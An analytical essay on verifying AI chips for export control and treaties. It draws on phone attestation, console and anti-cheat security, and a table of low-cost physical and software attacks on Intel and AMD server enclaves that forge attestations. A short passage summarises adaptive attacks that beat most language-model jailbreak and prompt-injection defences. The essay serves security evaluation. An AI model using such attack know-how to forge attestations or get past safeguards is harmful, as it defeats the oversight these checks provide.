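Android phones have been able to attest to their hardware and software since Android 7.0, as Barnes and Willden explain in *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (2019). From Android 8.0, Google required manufacturers to install an attestation key that it supplied. Each manufacturer put the same key in a whole batch of phones so that apps couldn't use it to recognise individual ones. The Android Open Source Project's *9.11. Keys and Credentials* gives 100,000 phones as an acceptable batch size.

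Most apps with this protection get it through Play Integrity, a Google service that tells the app's owner whether the app is unmodified and the phone is genuine. Elliott and Lynch (2025), in *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration*, list Uber, TikTok and Stripe among its users. They also report that apps using Play Integrity features see 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps, a figure Google (2024) had published a year earlier. This compares different apps rather than the same apps before and after adoption, and companies that install such checks probably fight fraud in other ways too.

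In May 2025 Google tightened the verdicts on phones with Android 13 or later. A phone now needs hardware-backed proof that it started the manufacturer's certified software. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* estimated that this would affect about 0.4% of responses, because most already used such evidence. The strictest verdict now also requires a security update from the past year, and Google expected about 14.5% fewer phones to receive it.

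A phone that nobody has tampered with can fail a strict attestation check simply because it no longer receives security updates. More than 40% of Android devices, over a billion in all, no longer receive them, according to Jungco (2026), in *Google Warns Over 1 Billion Android Phones Are Now at Risk*.

The figure of "billions of devices" counts phones that can attest, and the number whose attestations anyone checks must be smaller. Another Google protection, against risky installations, covered 2.8 billion Android devices in 2025, according to Android Authority, which gives an idea of how many are in use. But few apps request attestation directly. *KeyDroid* (2025), a study of key storage in Android apps, found that apps requested it for 0.98% of the keys they created. It also cites a January 2021 scan in which only 5 of 112,886 apps used it. These counts leave out apps that rely on Play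 Integrity.

### Leaked keys and their repair

Google's rules forbid manufacturers to ship phones with unencrypted attestation keys, but some did anyway, and people copied the keys. Anyone with a copy can make a modified phone look genuine. *Leaked Keyboxes*, by the attestation software firm A-SIT Plus, explains that Google can't fully automate its checks for unencrypted keys, so it relies partly on audits and manufacturers' own assurances.

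Google's remedy, introduced in 2019, was a public list of revoked keys. But when 100,000 phones share a key that leaks, Google must either revoke it, which makes every legitimate phone in the batch fail attestation, or leave it valid and let the cheating continue.

Community reports suggest that Google revokes keys within days or a couple of weeks once people trade them widely. Some sellers advertise keys that last for months or years, though A-SIT Plus is sceptical of them. Revocation is quick partly because heavy reuse attracts attention, so someone who kept a copied key to themselves might be able to use it for much longer. A-SIT Plus thinks leaked keys are of little use to large-scale fraudsters, who find phishing cheaper, and matter most when the attacker controls the device and can limit how often the key appears. A chip smuggler is more likely than most phone scammers to be in that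 position.

Google's longer-term fix was to stop sending private keys to factories. In the new scheme, the phone generates its own key pair and the factory records only the public half (Bires, *Upgrading Android Attestation*, 2022). The phone regularly gets short-lived certificates from Google over the internet. If Google learns that a phone is compromised, it can stop issuing certificates to that phone without affecting others. Bires expected certificates to last up to two months. By August 2026 the phones were changing keys every 14 days, according to Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026).

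The repair took a while. Bires said that Google would require the scheme from Android 13, but according to A-SIT Plus the requirement began with Android 15. Older phones keep their factory keys for as long as they are in use.

Verifiers also make mistakes, which even a perfect chip would not prevent. *Breaking Chains*, a 2025 Black Hat talk, described many flaws in the system one company used to check Android attestations and keep out bots. When Google replaced the root certificate at the top of the chain, verifiers had to add the new one by 10 April 2026, and Bayton warned that those who didn't would start rejecting most modern Android phones.

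### Apple's App Attest

Apple introduced App Attest in 2020. An app creates a key in the Secure Enclave, a protected component that the key can't leave, and Apple certifies that the key belongs to a genuine copy of that app on a genuine Apple device. Apple (2026) reported more than 2.5 billion active devices in January, an upper limit on the number that could use App Attest. Apple's *使用 App Attest 保护你的 App*, a 2026 session for developers, covers the extension of App Attest to Macs with macOS 27.

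Apple's App Attest certifies less than Google's service. *I-HITL* (2026), a paper on proving that a human approved an action, notes that Apple's statement doesn't cover the integrity of the operating system. The app's owner has to assume, without being able to check, that nobody has jailbroken the phone (altered its system to escape Apple's restrictions).

Apple warns in *Assessing fraud risk* that someone could modify one device and use it to produce valid statements for many customers. Apple can't rule this out, so it gives app owners a rough count of the keys certified for each device in the past 30 days. A high count suggests that one device is producing statements for many customers. The count can also rise for legitimate reasons, for instance when the owner reinstalls the app or passes the phone to someone else, so Apple advises developers to assess the risk before they block anyone.

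That advice is sensible for a shop or a bank, which can ask for another proof of identity or accept a small loss. An export regulator has fewer fallback checks, and they cost more.

### Twelve years of the Xbox One

A games console is meant to run only software that its maker has signed. A small program built permanently into the processor checks the next program before starting it, and each program then checks the one after it, up to the game. The maker can also refuse to let an altered console play online. Consoles are a better precedent for AI chips than cloud servers are, because the owner has the machine at home, can open it up, and may want the protection to fail so that pirated games will run.

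Hackers eventually broke the protection on most consoles, including the Xbox 360, which they defeated with a hardware attack. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports that people eventually hacked other consoles of the Xbox One's generation too, while the Xbox One remained largely untouched. Microsoft had released it in 2013, and in 2019 Microsoft security engineer Tony Chen gave a talk on how his team had protected it. The Xbox One could be cited as an example of mass-produced hardware that stayed secure in its owner's hands.

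At the RE//verse conference in 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack on the permanent start-up code in the Xbox One's processor. Pure Xbox (2026) dates the attack to more than 12 years after the console's release, and TechSpot calls it the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. The attack requires physical work on the machine and precise control of its voltage. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* reports that it works only on the original model and is impractical for widespread use, but that Microsoft can't patch it. The faulty code is part of the silicon, so fixing it would require a different chip.

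Going 12 years without a public breach is a very good result. NVIDIA has replaced the H100's generation twice in about four years, so an AI chip that went unbroken for 12 would be obsolete to most buyers by then. But TechSpot reports only the first public breach, and someone may have broken the console privately before that. Few of the attackers can have had a laboratory budget, so the record does not show that the console could have resisted a state for 12 years.

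### Anti-cheat on PCs

A PC owner can install anything, including cheats that aim for the player or show opponents through walls. Game publishers responded with anti-cheat software that runs deep inside the operating system, and some cheat makers then wrote cheats that start before it. Publishers have therefore begun to require two features that many PCs already have. Secure Boot lets a PC start only with software signed by a trusted party. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that stores keys and records what the PC loaded as it started.

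Kicevski (2021), in *Valorant's Vanguard Enforcing Both TPM and Secure Boot on Windows 11*, reported that Riot Games had begun requiring a TPM and Secure Boot to play its shooter Valorant on Windows 11. Riot later brought Vanguard, its anti-cheat system, to League of Legends. Before then, it estimated that as many as 1 in 15 League matches worldwide, and 1 in 5 in some regions, included a player using a cheating script or bot. Bans did little because cheaters could buy another cheap account. The Trusted Computing Group, which writes the TPM standard, says that a TPM can make it harder for a banned player to return by disguising the same PC as a new one.

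The large shooters followed in 2025. Trusted Computing Group's *Using a TPM to bolster anti-cheat measures in gaming* describes how the Call of Duty team introduced TPM and Secure Boot checks in one game that August to test them in live play before the next game came out. The same month, EA announced in *Secure Boot Information* (2025) that Battlefield 6 would require Secure Boot. EA also listed a TPM in the system requirements but left enforcement for later.

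EA published unusually detailed results. In an anti-cheat update titled *Battlefield 6*, the community manager EA_Leeuw reported that the share of players with Secure Boot switched on rose from 62.5% to 92.5% during the public trial. About a month after launch, EA had blocked 2.39 million cheat attempts. It estimated that about 98% of matches in the first week were free of cheaters, though this counts only cheating that EA can recognise. EA also tracked 190 cheat programs, devices and sellers, of which 183 had announced failures or detections, or gone offline. The other seven could still sustain cheating, because one reliable seller can supply every customer who can find it.

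EA_Leeuw concedes that people can bypass Secure Boot, as they can anything, but says that doing so leaves traces that help to catch them. EA seems to rely on those traces as much as on Secure Boot itself.

Some cheats have moved to hardware outside the game's reach, such as a separate device that reads the game's memory directly. An article for Riot by its anti-cheat specialist ItsGamerDoc disclosed a critical flaw in a range of modern motherboards that had helped such devices. Riot then required affected players to update their motherboard's firmware before they could play. Consoles have a milder version of the problem, in which the console's software can be genuine while the cheating happens in an accessory. Chavez, in *Vanguard x VALORANT*, discusses how Riot detects console players who plug in a mouse.

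These requirements also caused problems for honest players. PC Gamer reported complaints after the League rollout, including one from a player who said their only options were an older version of Windows or a new PC. In Battlefield 6, 1.5% of PC players still couldn't switch on Secure Boot. The same rate in the earlier example's million-chip fleet would affect 15,000 chips, three times the number that smugglers had diverted. AI servers are much more uniform than home PCs, though, so the rate should be lower.

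### How AI chips differ

The first four rows of the table are about attackers, and the last three are about what happens after one succeeds.

| | Phones | Consoles and PC games | AI chips under a governance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one successful cheat | A pirated app or a fraudulent account | Free games or an unfair match | A smuggled chip worth tens of thousands of dollars, or a concealed treaty breach |
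| Physical access | Owner carries the device | Owner has the machine at home | Owner keeps the chip for years, often on guarded premises |
| Attacker's budget | Hobbyists and criminal groups | Hobbyists and cheat sellers | Anything from a small broker to a state laboratory |
| Number of units | Billions | Tens of millions or more | Millions |
| Honest owners harmed by revoking one key | Up to 100,000 with the old shared keys, none with the new ones | Few, if the ban covers one machine | None, since each chip has its own key |
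| What one broken unit gives away | Sometimes a key that vouches for many modified phones | Often a cheat that sellers can copy | That chip's key, and experience that helps with the next |
| Who wants the check to work | App makers and most users | Publishers and most players | The regulator and some owners |

Phones and consoles, like AI chips, are in the hands of owners who might tamper with them, so physical access matters less as a difference than money does. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's estimate of the smuggling trade works out at $36,000 to $50,000 a chip. If a hardware attack cost $1,000 per unit in labour and equipment, hardly anyone would pay that to run pirated games on an old Xbox, but it would add only 2% or 3% to the price of a smuggled AI chip.

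An attack is profitable when *n*(*g* − *c*) > *F*, where *n* is the number of units, *g* the gain per unit, *c* the cost of applying the attack to each unit and *F* the cost of developing it. Console makers keep *g* low, so an attack can spread only if it costs almost nothing to apply. If a smuggler gained $10,000 from each chip and applying the attack cost $1,000 per chip, 1,000 chips would cover a development budget of $9 million.

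Small failure rates also matter more for chips than for games. EA can be pleased when 98% of matches are free of cheaters, because cheating in the other 2% doesn't add up to a larger harm. If 2% of a million exported chips evaded the controls, that would be 20,000 chips, more than the roughly 16,000 Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, and a determined buyer could gather a good share of them in one building.

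In principle, revoking a compromised key is less disruptive for AI chips than for Android phones. A privacy rule made Android phones share keys, so revoking one would also affect phones that had not been compromised. Identifying individual data-centre chips raises little privacy concern, and NVIDIA gives every H100 its own key, so revoking one affects only that chip. However, a flaw in permanent code, like the one in the Xbox One, would cast doubt on every chip of that model.

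Revocation hurts a cheater only if the cheater needs something from the verifier. A banned player can't join a match, and a phone with a revoked key may lose access to a banking app. A smuggled H100, by contrast, trains models just as well after NVIDIA revokes its certificate. The operating licences in CNAS's proposal would close this gap, because a chip would have to renew them to keep working.

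The companies behind the consumer systems also lose money when those systems fail. Cheating drives players away and fraud drives app makers away, so Google, Apple and the game publishers pay for years of repairs even though no law requires it. NVIDIA receives the same price for a chip whether or not someone later smuggles it. It has reasons to help prevent smuggling, such as avoiding stricter laws, but they are weaker than Riot's reasons to keep League of Legends playable.

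### What carries over

The precedent is good evidence that manufacturers can put a key in every unit, protect most of those keys, withdraw the ones that leak, and replace a root certificate while the fleet is in use. The cost per unit must be low, because the parts fit into phones and PCs that sell for a few hundred dollars. The precedent also supports the readiness argument's claims about whole fleets and about the organisations that have to run the system, which prototypes can't support. Elliott and Lynch advise app makers to collect verdicts without acting on them at first, study who fails, and then enforce in stages. A regulator could follow the same schedule with chips, although the one-year deadline in the later drafts of the Chip Security Act would leave little time.

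Phones and consoles are only partial evidence that AI chips could resist a skilled owner. The best evidence comes from StrongBox, a separate tamper-resistant chip that holds the keys in some Android phones. Android's rules require manufacturers to get it certified against recognised standards or have an accredited laboratory assess it against highly capable attackers. Google says even direct physical attacks can't extract its keys. If that is right, the key inside an AI chip could be much better protected than the Xbox One was, at a price a phone maker can afford.

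Protecting the key isn't enough, though. In its paper on credentials, Google says that the link between a key and the app that owns it is only as secure as the operating system. On an AI chip, a secure component might protect its key perfectly and still sign a false count of operations, because the much larger processor beside it supplies the count. Phone makers don't have to solve that problem, because phone attestation doesn't need to cover how much arithmetic a phone has done.

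The record of remote attestation in consumer devices doesn't show that an AI chip would withstand attack by a state that has it in a laboratory. The attackers in that record are mostly hobbyists, cheat sellers and fraudsters. States do attack phones, but usually to get data from other people's phones, not to make their own phones send false attestations to a verifier.

### Few chips and few sellers

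The strongest reply is that AI chips don't need to be as tamper-resistant as consumer devices, because there are fewer of them, they cost far more, and only a few firms sell them. A yearly inspection at $500 a unit would cost more than many phones are worth, but only about 1% of the price of a smuggled AI chip. CNAS points out that the supply chain for the most advanced chips sits within a few allied countries, so few governments would have to agree. It proposes chips that show lasting evidence of tampering, along with ownership tracking and occasional inspections, as a step before full tamper-proofing.

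I think this reply would work well against ordinary smuggling, but it changes the argument, because enforcement would now depend largely on inspectors and a register of owners. Attestation would help inspectors decide where to look first. We can learn little about running inspections or a register from the phone companies' experience.

Security flaws are easier to patch in a few thousand data centres than in a billion neglected phones. But fixing a flaw in permanent code requires replacing the hardware, and 10,000 chips at $36,000 to $50,000 each would cost $360 million to $500 million. A separate security module that a technician could swap would be much cheaper, which is a reason to design one before it is needed.

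The reply is weakest when a state keeps the chips on its own territory and turns inspectors away. The small number of chips doesn't help the verifier there, and their high price wouldn't stop the state from attacking them. A laboratory that destroyed 20 chips while learning to extract a key would lose at most $1 million of hardware.

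## Showing that a mechanism works and showing that it breaks

Hobbyists and cheat sellers have spent years attacking phones and consoles, so the manufacturers know roughly how well their protections hold up. Few AI governance prototypes have faced any attackers. Support for premise 4 of the readiness argument, that the mechanism works when the owner tries to make it fail, therefore comes mostly from what the builders expect.

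Evidence about this premise is lopsided. Let *A* be the set of attacks that a given adversary could carry out with its access, money and time. Then:

- "Secure" means that every attack in *A* fails.
- "Broken" means that at least one attack in *A* succeeds.

A mechanism is secure only if every possible attack on it fails, so one working attack proves that it is broken. Failed attacks cannot prove that it is secure, however many there are, because the possible attacks include some that nobody has thought of yet. Which attacks are possible also depends on the adversary model.

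A break shows only that an attack worked at least once on a particular machine with particular software. For a policy to fail, the attack also has to cost little compared with what the cheater gains, work on other units, escape the verifier's notice, and exploit a flaw that nobody can repair in time. Some real breaks fall well short of this. By delaying a computer's replies, researchers could shift its apparent position by 1,000 km, but delays can't help a distant chip meet a limit on reply times.

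### Five attacks on server enclaves

NVIDIA's confidential mode and the enclave evaluations of AI models both depend on enclaves in server processors. In autumn 2025, academic teams published three attacks on these enclaves that involve fitting a small device inside the server. Two more attacks followed in 2026, one of which uses only software.

| Attack | Access needed | Cost of equipment | What failed |
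|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, autumn 2025 | Physical access to a server with an older type of memory (DDR4) | Under €50 | Memory protection on Intel and AMD processors |
| WireTap, September 2025 | Physical access to a server with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel's attestation, through a stolen key |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical access to a server with current memory (DDR5), and control of its operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel's attestation, and secrets inside AMD's protected virtual machines |
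| Fabricked, April 2026 | Control of the server's start-up firmware | None, software only | AMD's memory protection and attestation |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Control of the server's software and brief physical access | Under $200 | Intel's and AMD's memory protection, and Intel's attestation |

The price for Battering RAM comes from researchers at KU Leuven, who built it with colleagues in Britain. An engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain network on enclaves, reports in the post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that the WireTap attack takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15. Before this work, researchers had put the cost of a similar set-up at around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues wanted to know whether a hobbyist could afford one, and in *TEE.fail* they used second-hand equipment to bring the cost below $1,000.

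Researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that had every security update and the highest trust rating. Anyone with such a key can sign a false report about any machine. The researchers signed a report full of nonsensical measurements, and Intel's checks still rated it as fully trusted. A real cheat would have filled in the measurements the verifier expected.

TEE.fail also affected AI chips indirectly. As SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains, the team could now fake the protected virtual machine that NVIDIA's confidential mode depends on. They presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own and ran AI workloads without any protection while passing the attestation check.

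Nobody in this work extracted a key from an NVIDIA chip, so a timed reply signed by the chip itself would still be good evidence of the chip's location. But a verifier can no longer rely on anything the server's main processor adds.

An attack similar to the borrowed attestation works in software. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The team showed that a customer can check a genuine server and then unknowingly send its data to a malicious one. They tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. In both attacks, the customer learns that a good machine exists and wrongly assumes that it is connected to that machine.

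Intel's server enclaves are more vulnerable to some attacks than its older enclaves for PCs. The PC version varied its encryption each time it wrote to memory, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that this resisted the kind of attack used in Battering RAM and TEE.fail. But it covered at most 512 MB, and servers needed up to a terabyte. Intel switched to a simpler encryption that could cover that much memory, and dropped some other protections. So someone could have tested the PC version thoroughly and learned little about the server version. Intel has told researchers that no software update can change the encryption, so the weakness will last as long as the processors do.

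### Why the vendors call these attacks out of scope

Intel replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption was never meant to stop someone with a device inside the machine, and cited its own 2021 paper, which had said so. It declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw, but noted that an optional setting on newer processors gives more protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a short notice about the later attack, kept the same position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said that AMD planned no mitigations, for the same reason.

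AMD handled Fabricked very differently. Researchers at ETH Zurich told the company about it in August 2025. The attack works through start-up firmware that the cloud operator controls and that is untrusted under AMD's adversary model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, AMD assigned a CVE, and its advisory lists firmware updates for the processor generation the team attacked and for older ones. Fabricked did at least as much damage to AMD's enclaves as the physical attacks, but AMD had promised to prevent this kind of attack and not physical ones.

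The vendors' position makes sense for a company that rents cloud servers. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, explains that the customer does not trust the cloud company to operate the software but does trust it to secure the building. Large data centres have guards, cameras and biometric locks. The Ritual engineer points out that an insider would have to bring in equipment, fit it to a running server and retrieve the data, and that several people would probably know. A cloud company that did this to its customers would risk a business worth far more than their data.

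The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to guard against. He has a point about the advertising, since companies often sell enclaves as protection even from the cloud provider. The technical documents, which fewer people read, make more careful claims.

In AI governance, the party under suspicion controls the building where the hardware sits. Some blockchain networks have a similar problem, because they let strangers run the network's machines as long as each machine passes attestation, and an operator who cheats can make money. Chuang and colleagues obtained the master key that protects private contracts on one such network, Secret, which had a market value of about $57 million. The Ritual engineer reviewed how networks responded to the attacks and found that every one that published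 a response either already screened its operators or began to. The engineer's employer depends on enclaves, which makes this unflattering account more credible.

The proposed remedies mostly add a statement about who holds the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) notes that an attestation report contains no evidence about whether the site keeps attackers away from the hardware, and proposes pairing the report with a second statement signed by the cloud provider. This helps a blockchain network whose users trust Google's physical security, but not a treaty partner if the cloud provider belongs to the country under inspection.

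*Attestable Audit* (2026), a different paper from Schnabl and colleagues' *Attestable Audits*, recommends that a neutral third party host the enclave so that nobody with a reason to cheat has physical access to it. The Gemini evaluation, which Google announced ten months after TEE.fail was published, didn't meet this standard because it ran in Google's own cloud.

### Cheap, repeatable, undetected, unrepaired

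Suppose a rule requires developers to prove compliance only with attestations from servers in their own buildings. An eight-chip server is worth roughly $288,000 to $400,000 at the smuggling prices that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites. The equipment for TEE.fail would add at most a third of one per cent to that price, and the owner could reuse it on other servers.

An attacker can use one stolen Intel key to sign for any number of servers. A regulator with a list of which processor is in which server would notice the same key being used for hundreds of servers, so a careful owner would attack each server separately. If 15 minutes per server were realistic outside a laboratory, one technician could attack 1,000 servers in 250 hours, or about six weeks of work. Intel is developing a way for machines to get new identities after a compromise, but an owner who still had the machine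 could repeat the attack.

So premise 4 is false for this rule, because TEE.fail meets all four conditions against it. The attack does much less to a rule that puts the enclave in a neutral data centre or has inspectors seal the server's case. Someone who writes that "confidential computing is broken" has to say which rule they mean.

DDRop shows why the exact configuration matters. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that researchers made a machine under their control pass attestation as a trusted one. They also read a victim's memory and switched its virtual machine into a debugging mode, but they demonstrated these results only in the default setting of Intel's protection. They said they were publishing their designs, which makes the attack easier to repeat.

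### What silence is worth

If testers attack a prototype and find nothing, how much should that raise anyone's confidence? It depends on how likely they were to find a flaw if there was one. Call that chance *d*, and let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the prototype is secure. A secure prototype always passes, and a flawed one passes with probability 1 − *d*, so after a test that finds nothing the probability that it is secure is

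*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)).

| Chance that testers would find an existing flaw | Starting at 50% | Starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 22% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 90% | 91% | 71% |

With a 10% chance of finding a flaw, the test provided little evidence of security. If nobody attacked the prototype, as seems to be the case for the H100 location demonstration, *d* is zero and the probability that it is secure does not change.

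If two teams use the same methods and find no flaw in a mechanism, their results are weaker evidence that it is sound than they appear to be. If each team has an independent 50% chance of finding an existing flaw, together they have a 75% chance, and finding none raises the probability that the mechanism is sound from 50% to 80%. If the second team only repeats the first team's tests, the probability stays at the 67% reached after the first team's clean result.

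Secrecy also weakens the evidence. Suppose skilled attackers have a 90% chance of finding a flaw if one exists, but half of those who find one would keep it for their own use. The public then has a 45% chance of hearing about an existing flaw, so hearing of none would raise a 50% probability that the mechanism is sound to only about 65%. State laboratories are presumably good at finding flaws but unlikely to disclose them.

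Estimating *d* is the hard part because it depends on the testers' skill, access, time and motivation. Before 2025, many enclave users felt safer because they believed physical attacks needed an expensive laboratory. Few people had tried cheap attacks, so the lack of known ones was weak evidence that none were possible.

### What builders and attackers publish

Skilled attacks that fail go unpublished, because builders publish systems that work and attackers publish attacks that succeed. A team that spends six months failing to break a chip has little to put in a paper, although its failure is exactly the evidence needed to support premise 4. Paid reviews such as NCC Group's are a partial exception, if the client agrees to release them.

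The record of breaks also makes systems look more fragile than they are. Headlines seldom mention the settings or access an attack required, and breaks, like other results, can fail to replicate, as some early forgeries of training records did.

Machine learning has an unusually good record of what happens when outsiders retest a defence. In the 2010s researchers found that tiny changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it, and many groups published defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference. Seven relied on an effect that hid information standard attacks needed. The three researchers designed attacks to get around that effect, and these defeated six of the defences completely and one partly.

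Researchers call such attacks adaptive, meaning that the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack for it. Builders then started using adaptive attacks in their own tests. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen defences, most of whose builders had tried to test them this way. Builders seem to find it hard to attack their own work with full conviction.

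Five years later, Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined twelve language-model defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that a model reads. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. In the calculation above, the builders' tests had a low *d*, and nobody could tell that from the results.

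The attackers chose which defences to examine in the two later studies, so the failure rate across all defences may be lower than in those studies. Attacking software is also quicker and cheaper than attacking a chip. The order of events still carries over to governance, because a builder can test only against attacks that exist, while someone trying to cheat starts work after seeing the finished design.

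Hardware makers have had similar trouble with repairs. The group behind Battering RAM had broken AMD's enclaves a year earlier with $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek, and its new device got past the newer defences. For a year, NVIDIA recommended error-correcting memory as the answer to Rowhammer, a way of corrupting data by disturbing neighbouring memory cells. *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026) reported that a stronger attack called GPUThor had undermined that advice. GPUThor affects workstation cards and does not involve attestation, but it shows the risk of calling a flaw fixed because the known attack has stopped working.

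### Claims that no evidence can refute

So far the asymmetry has worked against builders, but Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley described a version that works against their critics in *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016). Breaking a system can disprove the claim that its protections are enough, but a claim that a protection is necessary can't be disproved in the same way. If a system without the protection goes unbroken for ten years, people who call the protection necessary can always say that the attack is still to come.

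Herley concluded that security advice only grows, because a new or even imagined attack is a reason to add a protection, but no observation is a reason to drop one.

In the dispute over AI chips, an opponent can keep asking for one more safeguard. Someone who says that location checks are worthless until every chip sits in a tamper-proof case is claiming that the case is necessary, and years of successful checks wouldn't refute that. The claim becomes testable if the critic names the attacker, the attack and a price. For example, a laboratory can test whether a smuggler could fake a particular chip's location for under $5,000.

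Builders can make claims specific enough for one experiment to refute. "Enclaves are secure" was too vague for that, since Intel could reply that it had never meant physical attacks. Had the claim been that forging an attestation costs at least $100,000, Chuang and colleagues would have refuted it.

### Matt Blaze and the Clipper chip

The US government has already tried to build a policy into a chip whose owner might want the policy to fail. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip for encrypted telephones. The encryption was strong, but the government would hold a copy of each chip's key in escrow. With each conversation the chip sent an extra field of data that officials with a warrant could use to listen in. The receiving chip decrypted the conversation only if this field passed a check.

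Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a prototype and published the results in 1994 as *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*. He found that the checksum meant to reject forged law-enforcement access fields was only 16 bits long, so about one in 65,536 random fields would pass. The prototype's own hardware could find one in about 42 minutes on average. A user could then encrypt messages with the government's strong cipher and prevent the government from reading them with its escrowed keys.

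Blaze's break required a 42-minute wait, which is awkward before a phone call but tolerable for stored messages. A longer check would have made the search impractical. The National Security Agency, which designed the system, replied that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would choose a simpler method. That was probably true, since people could buy other encryption, but the agency was conceding that the mechanism would work mainly on people who didn't mind it.

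Blaze's finding is useful because it shows where such a chip can fail, although public opposition and a lack of buyers did more to end Clipper. The cipher that protected the user held up well, but the small check that enforced the policy was weak, and one outsider with a prototype found this before the chip was in wide use.

### Locks that can be picked

An imperfect mechanism can still deter people who aren't determined, slow down those who are, and leave traces of what they did. Enclaves keep some of this value even against TEE.fail. Without an enclave, a dishonest administrator can read a server's memory remotely. With one, somebody has to open the machine and attach a device, which takes planning and creates witnesses. A company could blame false logs on a misconfiguration, but it would struggle to find an innocent explanation for such a device in its servers.

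Delaying a break also helps, because a protection that lasted as long as the Xbox One's would outlast the working life of most AI chips. Traces are useful after a key leaks, because signatures from the same key in two countries on the same day reveal the leak.

A forged attestation can leave the verifier worse off than having no mechanism, because it falsely indicates that a site is compliant. Suppose that without attestation, inspectors would visit a random 2% of sites each year. With attestation, they visit 10% of the sites that fail the check and 1% of those that pass. An owner who can forge a pass has halved the risk of a visit. These numbers are invented, but any inspectorate that saves money by visiting passing sites less often will face the same problem. It can avoid this by keeping random visits at 2% regardless of the attestation results.

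### After a break

If a mechanism still works against the attackers it usually faces, a break should change what its supporters claim for it. After TEE.fail, for example, the partners in the Gemini evaluation can say that Google could have seen the questions only by tampering with a machine or abusing software it controlled, but they shouldn't say that Google was unable to see them.

The design should change if the flaw is in a replaceable part or if another layer can cover it. AMD could patch the flaw that Fabricked exploited. A longer checksum would have dealt with Blaze's attack on Clipper, and the blockchain networks began screening operators. But each change produces a new system, so earlier tests that found no flaws no longer count for much. Someone has to attack the new version, preferably someone who had no part in designing it.

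A proposal should be abandoned after a break if the adversary it is meant to restrain can carry out the attack cheaply, repeatedly and with little risk of detection, the flaw can't be repaired, and nothing else in the proposal would catch that adversary. By this standard, a treaty that relied entirely on attestations from server processors in the other side's buildings should be abandoned today. Its supporters could revive it if Intel or AMD sold a server processor with better memory encryption and skilled attackers had tried for some time to defeat it and failed.

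## Pilots that are built to be attacked

Few skilled attackers will volunteer to test a prototype that runs on a handful of chips, so a builder who wants evidence for premise 4, that the mechanism works against an unwilling owner, has to recruit them. The strength of that evidence depends largely on how much control over the test the builder gives up.

At a minimum, someone other than the pilot's builders has to attack it and choose the conditions, and the two sides have to agree beforehand what counts as failure and that the results will be published either way.

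### Sixteen chips in a working data centre

Lucid Computing, which develops location checks and power monitoring for AI chips, announced a pilot of this kind in 2026. According to its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the company will fit its equipment to two servers with eight H100s each at a government-funded research institute. The servers will run the institute's live workloads, so power use and network traffic should vary as they do in normal use.

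The pilot covers three claims:

- **Where the chips are.** A control module starts before the rest of the server, checks the firmware of the other parts and gives the server an identity that auditors can compare with its physical location.
- **How the chips are used.** A signed manifest lists the declared jobs, and a separate computer in the cluster compares it with readings of power use and network activity.
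- **Which model is loaded.** Enclaves on the main processor and the GPUs attest to the model.

Ideally, a cheater would have to fool several kinds of evidence at once. The system records measurements of the network traffic without keeping its contents.

The institute writes the attack plan, and Lucid doesn't see it in advance. The planned attacks include substituting firmware, forging attestations, falsifying power readings, hiding network traffic and tampering with the hardware. Before testing, both sides agree on publication terms, which, unusually, include publishing the results even if the attacks fail.

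The attackers also work for the organisation that runs the building, so they can have prolonged physical access, which cloud vendors' security promises do not cover.

Lucid set four targets in advance. Its estimates of computation from power use should fall within 10% of benchmark figures for the H100. The system should detect unauthorised movement of the chips and network traffic above an approved threshold. Lucid also committed to fixing every flaw found in the tests that has a CVE rated High or Critical.

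A 10% error on 16 chips amounts to the work of 1.6 chips. On 100,000 H100s it would amount to the work of 10,000, enough to repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B in a little over four months. This is a worst case, because errors that vary at random from server to server would largely cancel out across a big cluster. But a dishonest owner would look for workloads that make every estimate too low. The target compares the estimates with benchmarks, which presumably weren't designed to fool the estimator, so the pilot needs a second target for workloads designed to do so.

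The detection targets don't specify error rates. They also need a limit on false alarms, because a system that raised an alarm every hour would detect every move. The number of trials matters too, because a system that caught all ten of a red team's server moves could still have a true miss rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

Less obviously, the repair target excludes attacks that never receive a CVE. Vendors don't always issue CVEs for physical attacks, as Intel's response to WireTap showed. Lucid's third claim relies on enclaves, so the red team might defeat it with a physical attack that doesn't count towards the target. Counting any attack that makes the system accept a false claim would close the gap.

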